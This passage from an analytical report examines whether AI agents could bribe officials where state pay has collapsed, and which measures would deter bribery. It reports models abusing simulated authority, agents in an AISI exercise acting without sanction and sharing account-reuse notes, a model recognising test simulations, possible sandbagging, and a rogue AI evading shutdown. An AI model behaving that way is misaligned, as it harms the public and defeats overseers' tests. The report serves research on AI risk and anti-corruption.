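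Persuasion would matter more if it stopped officials from reporting offers. Under the earlier assumptions, an offer is worth making only if fewer than 9.7% of officials would report it. If, for example, 16% would report an ordinary offer and a skilful approach cut this to 8%, the offer would become worth making. Donors don't have to decide whether to report a bribe, so we can't infer from success at raising donations whether an AI could have this effect on officials.

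Persuasion is also of limited use once the deal has begun. An official whose payment is late will want the money more than an explanation, and one with a new superior to satisfy may have to end the arrangement.

### Models that play corrupt officials

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether AI models misuse power themselves. The models played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament in three invented systems of government. Another model read the transcripts and marked any corruption, and human reviewers checked 200 of the 28,112 segments.

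Claude 4.5 Sonnet abused its authority or traded favours in 60% of runs under a system of government loosely based on the American federal government, but in none under a system with more collective oversight, which the researchers labelled socialist. Qwen3.5-4b, a small model, did so in every run under all three systems of government.

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the design of the institution usually matters more than the choice of model, except for models capable enough to misbehave under any design. The exception is doubtful, because Qwen3.5-9b did somewhat better than the smaller 4b version under the socialist system. Most of the percentages are multiples of ten, so each combination was probably run about ten times, and chance could explain some of the differences.

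The study is weak evidence about whether a model could bribe a person. A model in the role of an official already has power and only has to decide whether to misuse it. It has no salary to lose or family to feed, so its choices also do not show how an unpaid customs officer would respond. It deals only with other models, and a program determines what happens next. To bribe a real official, a model would have to work out whom to approach, get the money to that person and cope if the person cheated. How corruptly a model behaves in the simulation does not show whether it could do these things.

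The simulation is more relevant to governments thinking of replacing unpaid officials with software. An AI in a licensing office would not need a salary, but it could still act dishonestly.

### Managing a corrupt relationship for months

A buyer who wants officials to stay silent has to keep the arrangement going as they make new demands or are replaced, and even a small weekly risk of failure adds up over a year. If an agent had a 2% chance each week of making a mistake that ended the arrangement, it would have about a 35% chance of getting through 52 weeks. With a weekly risk of 0.5%, it would have about a 77% chance.

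The trials described above were too short to show whether agents can do this. Opus 4.7 had four days to make money, and the unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's exercise took place between 25 and 28 July. In that exercise, an agent left public messages telling other agents on the same task how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A rogue AI might use similar notes to keep dealing with an official after someone shut down the copy that made the first approach. The official would still have to accept the replacement, and anyone who found the notes could read them.

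Researchers could measure this ability without involving a real official. In Van Veldhuizen's laboratory experiment, volunteers played officials who could take bribes, and a longer version could include an AI buyer. Consenting adults who knew they might be dealing with software would play inspectors and brokers in an invented country, with each week counting as a month. Inspectors would earn a small wage in real money and could either accept bribes in game money worth a few dollars or report the buyer for a reward. The organisers would dismiss some bribe-takers at random and transfer others to new posts.

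Researchers would randomly assign half the inspectors to deal with an AI agent and half to deal with a human buyer who had the same budget. They would then count how many arrangements lasted for 12 game months, what they cost, and how often the buyer noticed that an inspector had stopped cooperating. If human buyers faced a 5% risk of exposure each month, 54% of their arrangements would last. If mistakes by AI buyers doubled that risk, 28% of theirs would last. With a little over 50 arrangements in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

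The organisers would need to keep the agent on a closed system with no internet access, since AISI's models searched for real people when they had it. An independent ethics board should approve the game and be able to stop it. The researchers should publish success rates but not the messages that worked, because people could use them as a guide to bribery.

Players in a game do not risk prison, so they would probably take bribes more readily than real officials. Comparing AI buyers with human ones in the same game would partly correct for this. A poor result would apply only to the model tested, so researchers would need to repeat the game as models improved.

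A model might also behave differently because it knew it was in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Recognising the simulation would be a serious problem in a study of whether a model chooses to bribe people. It matters less when the researchers openly ask the model to do its best, although a model could still perform badly on purpose.

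## Whether paying officials again closes the gap

In July 2010 Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries, partly to stop them from taking bribes on the roads. Over the next two years, officers spent longer pressing truck drivers for money and took more from them. Higher pay has worked better elsewhere, mostly where corrupt officials also faced a real risk of punishment. Restoring pay after a collapse would probably reduce bribery somewhat, but would rarely stop a wealthy buyer on its own.

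### Ghana's police

The police had long been the worst-paid public workers in Ghana, and they were the first to move to a new national pay scale. Other groups got much smaller raises when they joined it, and some protested or threatened to strike.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied the road from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. On more than 2,100 trips between 2006 and 2012, truck drivers wrote down how long officials delayed them at each stop and what they paid. The main analysis used difference-in-differences to compare the police, whose pay had doubled, with Ghanaian customs officers on the same road, whose pay had not. Another comparison added officers in Burkina Faso who stopped the same trucks.

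After the raise, the police spent 19% longer trying to get a bribe, or about 1.6 extra minutes, relative to customs officers. The amount they took per stop rose by 25% to 28%, or about 25 cents, and the increase was about a third in the comparison with Burkina Faso. The police also let trucks go without paying at 19% of stops, up from 10%. But they stopped trucks 8% more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before, and the bribes were larger.

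Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang explain this by suggesting that officers have a target income, which the raise may have increased. Suppose an officer on $200 a month thinks $250 is a proper income and takes $50 in bribes to reach it. His salary then doubles to $400, but he now expects to live like other people with good jobs and sets a new target of $500, so the shortfall grows to $100. The idea came from a taxi driver in Accra, who said the raise had made policemen "more important" people who needed the income to match.

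Nobody measured what the officers thought they should earn, so this interpretation is plausible but untested. Some of the results also fit the price formula, in which an official with a better-paid post wants a larger bribe before risking it. Bribes of one cedi became rarer after the raise, while two-cedi bribes and stops without a bribe became more common. But officers protecting a better job should also have taken fewer bribes per trip, and they didn't.

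The increase in the size of bribes is less certain than the increase in the time officers spent asking for them. Police bribes had already been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang advise some caution. They point out that even if the earlier trend only continued, the raise still failed to reduce bribes.

A more important limit is that the study cannot show whether officers became less willing to take money to ignore forbidden cargo. An expert checked each truck's papers before the trip, and only drivers whose papers were in order took part. About a third of long-haul trucks qualified. The officers were therefore mostly extorting money from drivers on lawful journeys. Officers might well demand more from honest drivers but also turn away a smuggler who could cost them a much better job.

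Ghana also raised police pay above any earlier level instead of restoring pay that officers had lost. An official whose salary fell from $1,000 to $100 may still think of $1,000 as normal, so getting it back could close the shortfall rather than create a new one. Restoring pay after a collapse might therefore work better than Ghana's raise did, though this is untested. It would also be expensive, judging by Ghana, where the public wage bill grew by 47% between 2011 and 2012 as the new pay scale spread to other workers.

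### Pay and the risk of punishment

Ghana did not strengthen enforcement when it raised police pay, but Buenos Aires began a crackdown on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies that should cost about the same everywhere. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months and later rose, but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

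Higher pay was associated with lower prices only later, when auditing was moderate. At the start, when officials could expect the most auditing, pay made no difference, probably because officials who are almost certain to be dismissed turn down nearly every bribe whatever they earn. In a state whose investigators have gone unpaid, officials probably have almost nothing to fear, so extra pay would do little to deter them.

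The prices hospitals pay for supplies are only an indirect sign of corruption. Bris and colleagues point out that officials may follow the rules more closely when they know someone is watching, even if they were not corrupt before. Hospital staff may simply have shopped around more.

Their own study of Hong Kong departments, which linked higher pay with less corruption, measures bribery more directly. They calculated average pay by dividing each department's staff spending by its number of employees. To measure the size of bribes, they went through about 7,000 press releases from the anti-corruption commission and counted only money that officials had asked for or accepted. One weakness is that average pay can rise because a department has more senior staff, without anyone getting a raise.

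Higher pay had not always seemed likely to help in Hong Kong. In 1868 the governor opposed a raise for the police because he expected "the acceptance of bribes in addition to increased salaries". A century later the police still investigated corruption themselves. In 1973 a senior officer, Peter Godber, used a police pass to get past immigration controls and flee to London. Investigators had found bank deposits worth five times his total earnings from 20 years of service.

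An independent commission took over the following year. Courts usually sent corrupt officials to prison, and a 1971 law already required officials to explain wealth they could not have earned from their salaries. All the pay data come from after the commission opened, so the study is good evidence for raising pay where enforcement is strict but weak evidence for raising it elsewhere.

The threat of prison also raises a badly paid official's price. The official in the earlier example, whose price is $368, could earn $250 a month elsewhere after dismissal. If conviction also ended that outside income for good, the official would stand to lose $400 a month rather than $150, and the price would rise to $980. That is more than a $200 raise would achieve without the threat of prison.

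Georgia's experience fits this pattern, although the country differs from Hong Kong in many other ways. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* describes, in its review of earlier research, a large pay rise for Georgian police that was part of a wider police reform and led to much less corruption.

### Who gets the raise

Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin attribute the mixed results to how unequal public pay already is. They measured inequality as the ratio of public employees' weekly pay at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th.

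When this ratio was below about 5, higher public pay was associated with less corruption. At about 5.5, higher pay made no significant difference, and above 6 it was associated with more corruption. The ratio was 2.6 in Croatia and 9.5 in Brazil.

The researchers suggest several possible reasons. A percentage raise gives the most money to senior officials, who might use it to move in the same circles as businesspeople willing to pay them. Large differences in pay could also lead to bribery inside an office. If a bad report would cost a worker a large bonus, the worker has more reason to bribe the supervisor who writes it.

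These explanations are speculative, and the evidence has weaknesses. The corruption scores reflect people's perceptions, and corruption might influence pay rather than the other way round. To address this possible reverse causation, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues predicted public pay from the share of private-sector workers with contracts, but that share only weakly predicted their main measure of pay.

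The study still gives governments a reason to consider how to divide a raise. Suppose public salaries run from $100 to $600 a month. Doubling them all leaves the highest salary at six times the lowest, while adding $200 to each gives a range of $300 to $800 and reduces the ratio to about 2.7. The flat supplement is cheaper and gives more to the lowest-paid clerks. But it isn't clearly better in every country, because the same estimates suggest that narrowing the pay gap may increase corruption where public pay is very low.

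### Getting wages to officials

Foreign donors can pay officials when the state cannot. According to Zoughaib and colleagues, foreign aid saved Lebanon's schools, health services and security forces from complete collapse. But salary support went mainly to the military and senior officials, while lower-ranking civil servants got little or nothing. Donors also dealt with each ministry separately, which let politicians direct the money to their supporters.

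Donors in that position may miss the clerks and inspectors a buyer is most likely to approach, since few of them are senior. Lebanon's own spending had a similar bias. Its personnel budget for missions abroad was 47 times as large in 2024 as in 2019, while spending on staff in oversight bodies lagged behind.

Temporary support is also a weak deterrent, because officials know it may end. At a 5% risk of dismissal, a permanent supplement of $200 a month would add $490 to the price of a bribe, while one the official expected to last only a year would add about $105. When the donor leaves, the official loses pay a second time.

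The cost of raising pay depends heavily on which officials receive it. Paying $200 a month to everyone on Lebanon's public payroll, about 300,000 people including retirees, would cost $720 million a year. Paying it only to the 8,000 full-time ministry staff would cost about $19 million. Zoughaib and colleagues recommend a census of public employees, which would also find "ghost workers", names on the payroll with nobody doing the job. They want raises to go into basic salaries rather than allowances, so that pensions recover too. Better pensions would also help deter bribery.

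Some officials lose pay that the state has already sent. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, superiors and accountants used to hand out wages in cash, and many kept a share. In 2011 the government began paying salaries into bank and mobile-money accounts instead. For teachers, this cut the number of intermediaries from six to two.

Cha’ngom and Tchoupé (2025), in *Reform of the Payroll System and “Intra-civil Servant’s Corruption”*, analysed interviews with 2,233 civil servants in 15 provinces about deductions from wages, embezzlement, and bribes that superiors demanded from staff. Civil servants reported at least one of these abuses in 39% of cases where they were not paid through a bank and 10% of cases where they were. People who switched to bank pay early may have differed from those who waited, so the researchers also estimated its effect using differences in access to banks between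 provinces, and found a reduction of about 36 percentage points.

The change was cheap. The government paid banks $3.60 a month for each account, and later $2.60. For 5,000 officials, the higher fee comes to $216,000 a year. The state also stopped paying wages to people who did not exist.

But superiors may have found other ways to take money. One of the researchers' estimates suggests that they demanded more bribes from their staff once they could no longer deduct from wages, although a simpler comparison suggests they demanded fewer. Civil servants also had to recall abuses from years earlier, and those interviewed later reported fewer abuses.

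Cha’ngom and Tchoupé argue that staff whose superiors take their wages are more likely to demand bribes from the public, but they did not measure the bribes. Kinshasa's traffic police are a reason for doubt, because commanders there were still setting quotas and collecting most of the bribes in mid-2015, although the government had started moving police to bank pay in late 2012. Bank pay also does not help when the wages have not arrived, as some South Sudanese civil servants found after queuing for hours in October 2026.

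### Training, rewards and penalties

A government without money for salaries can try to change how officials see their work. *Police Officers as Service Providers and Agents of Change* (Serra, 2023) describes a two-day ethics course for traffic police in Ghana's Greater Accra region. In an earlier survey, about 60% of officers said they had joined to help the community. The course used discussions and role play to revive that motive, then encouraged officers to see themselves as a group that could change the police. Nine months later, officers who had taken part received a lapel pin at an official ceremony.

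The researchers invited officers from 21 randomly chosen districts to the course and left 11 as a comparison. Twenty months after the course, they telephoned 412 officers and asked each to toss a coin four times and report the results, which nobody could check. Each reported tail earned 10 cedis, slightly less than an average hour's wage. Trained officers were about 18 percentage points less likely to report three or four tails, a relative drop of nearly 30%.

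An honest group would report three or four tails about 31% of the time. Serra's figures imply that untrained officers did so more than 60% of the time and trained officers more than 40%, so the course seems to have reduced cheating without ending it. A two-day course rarely has a measurable effect so much later. But an officer who won't lie for a few dollars may still accept several months' salary to ignore a container, and nobody measured whether trained officers took fewer bribes.

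Customs agencies have tried more direct incentives. *Characteristics of effective reward and sanction schemes in the customs sector* (Jenkins and Gogidze, 2024) reviews several schemes, some of which backfired. Thailand offered customs officers up to 25% of the value of shipments they confiscated, hoping this would be worth more to them than bribes for accepting fake invoices. Instead, the reward gave officers a new reason to extort importers, who began paying them to hurry their long searches for irregularities.

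Cameroon offered inspectors 10% of the fines they imposed, but this had no visible effect, apparently because corrupt deals paid better. Letters of congratulation, better career prospects and the threat of a move to a less lucrative post worked better, especially the threat. Inspectors may care more about their unofficial income than their salary, and the state can take that income away by transferring them, without having to prove a crime or spend much money.

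Cameroon and Madagascar also gave customs officers individual performance contracts. Revenue rose and clearance times fell, which is useful for a state that needs money to pay its staff. But an officer can collect more duty from hundreds of importers and still let one dangerous shipment through, so these results are weak evidence about whether a buyer could still purchase an officer's silence.

Rewards for reporting bribes look more promising when the briber is a stranger. Jenkins and Gogidze describe an experiment in China by Wu and Abbink, in which participants played importers and customs officers who could agree on a bribe to avoid duty. When either side could report the deal and collect a reward, bribery fell sharply among pairs who did not expect to meet again, but the reward had only a weak effect on pairs who expected to keep dealing with each other.

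A remote buyer usually starts as a stranger, so an official would have good reason to report the offer and take the reward. If the government paid $10,000 for each useful report and received 100 a year, the scheme would cost $1 million a year. A buyer could make the reward less effective by working through a broker who deals with the official every month. Officials also need somewhere safe to report. An officer in Kinshasa who reported an offer to a commander might be telling the person who had arranged the deal.

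### What $12 million a year would buy

Suppose a government has 5,000 gatekeeper officials like the one in the example and gives each a supplement of $200 a month, at a total cost of $12 million a year. The table compares this supplement with other measures, using the price formula and the buyer from earlier, who loses $20,000 without the official's help and $200,000 if an official reports the offer. As before, half of what the buyer pays goes to a broker.

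| Measure | What officials want for one favour | The buyer gives up if more than this share of officials would report an offer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $368 | 9.7% |
| $200 supplement | $858 | 9.2% |
| Chance of dismissal doubles to 10% | $735 | 9.3% |
| Supplement and doubled chance of dismissal | $1,715 | 8.4% |
| Second approval by an independent official | $735 for both | 4.8% |

The supplement more than doubles the cost of bribing an official, which would matter to a buyer with little money. Buying an official's silence every month would cost about $20,600 a year instead of $8,800. The $5,000 that the AI model Opus 4.7 failed to increase in its four-day trial would last less than three months rather than nearly seven. The increase would matter little to a buyer prepared to spend $10,000 on a single permit.

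To make these officials refuse $10,000, the government would have to pay each of them about $4,030 a month. This would cost about $236 million a year extra for all 5,000. With the $200 supplement alone, the chance of dismissal would have to reach 58% before they refused. A poor state cannot outbid a wealthy buyer, because it has to pay every official every month, while the buyer needs to pay only the few officials it needs.

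The supplement could even lower the price of some officials. If officials gave up $300 of routine bribes in return for $200 of extra pay, their posts would be worth less to them, and the price would fall from $368 to about $123. An official who stopped taking small bribes out of conscience would probably refuse a large one too, but one who stopped only because the government had begun to watch for petty extortion might still take one.

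A better argument for the supplement is that it affects who stays in the job. In this example, staying leaves an honest official $150 a month worse off without the supplement and $50 better off with it. If enough honest officials stayed to raise the share who would report an offer from 7% to 10%, even a rich buyer would do better not to offer a bribe. Pay could therefore deter a buyer who can outbid the state, but the effect depends on how many officials would report an offer, and nobody has measured that in a country where pay has collapsed.

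### Second approvals, rotation and outside audits

Requiring two officials to approve a sensitive permit adds little to the total bribe, but it makes the buyer more likely to approach someone who would report the offer. If 7% of officials would report an offer, the chance that at least one of two would is about 13.5%. In the table's example, the added risk is enough to deter a buyer who would have bribed a single official.

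If the government needed 500 extra officials on $300 a month to handle these permits, it would pay them $1.8 million a year, less than a sixth of the cost of the supplement. This example is theoretical, and a trial would have to show whether requiring a second signature works. The benefit depends on the two officials being independent, because a superior who controls both can sell their signatures together. An extra signature also gives officials another chance to extort money from lawful applicants, so it makes sense only for the small number of approvals that could do serious harm.

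Rotating inspectors is better suited to preventing long-term silence. If inspectors move on after a year, a buyer who wants to hide a site for three years has to approach three of them. If 7% of inspectors would report an offer, the chance that at least one of the three does is about 20%. Jenkins and Gogidze cite a recommendation to combine rotation with rewards for reporting, because moving staff keeps officials and payers from getting to know each other.

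Moving officials between posts has drawbacks besides the cost of travel and housing. New inspectors know less about the area and may miss things their predecessors would have noticed. Officials who expect to lose a lucrative post soon also have less reason to protect it, so they will accept smaller bribes. And if superiors sell the best postings, as some did in Kinshasa, frequent moves let them sell more often. Assigning posts by a random draw that outsiders supervise would reduce that risk.

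Outside auditors can discover a problem even when every local official has taken a bribe. Suppose inspectors from another region visit a randomly chosen tenth of certified sites each year. If a buyer needs to hide a problem at one site for three years, that site has about a 27% chance of a visit in that time. The buyer cannot easily bribe the inspectors in advance, because nobody knows which site they will visit or who will go. With 2,000 sites and visits at $500 each, the programme would cost $100,000 a year.

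Audits also increase the risk for officials who take bribes. In the table, the supplement alone adds $490 to the price of a bribe. Doubling the chance of dismissal alone adds $368, three quarters as much, so it is better value if it costs less than $9 million a year. Together the two measures add $1,348, more than the sum of their separate effects, because dismissal is more likely and a dismissed official loses more.

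Some evidence suggests that audits can have lasting effects. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, found that Brazilian municipalities relied more on merit and less on discretion in managing their staff after being audited, and that this improvement lasted four to five years. Better staffing doesn't necessarily mean less bribery, though, and Brazil's auditors were being paid.

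Lagunes (2017) argues that monitoring works only if wrongdoers risk punishment. An auditor's report will not worry an inspector if the prosecutor has stopped coming to work or the inspector's superior can suppress the report. A government emerging from a pay collapse therefore has good reason to restore the pay of a small group of auditors, investigators and judges early, instead of letting them fall behind as Lebanon did. With only a few hundred such officials, it could raise each one's pay by far more than $200 a month and still spend much less than $12 million.
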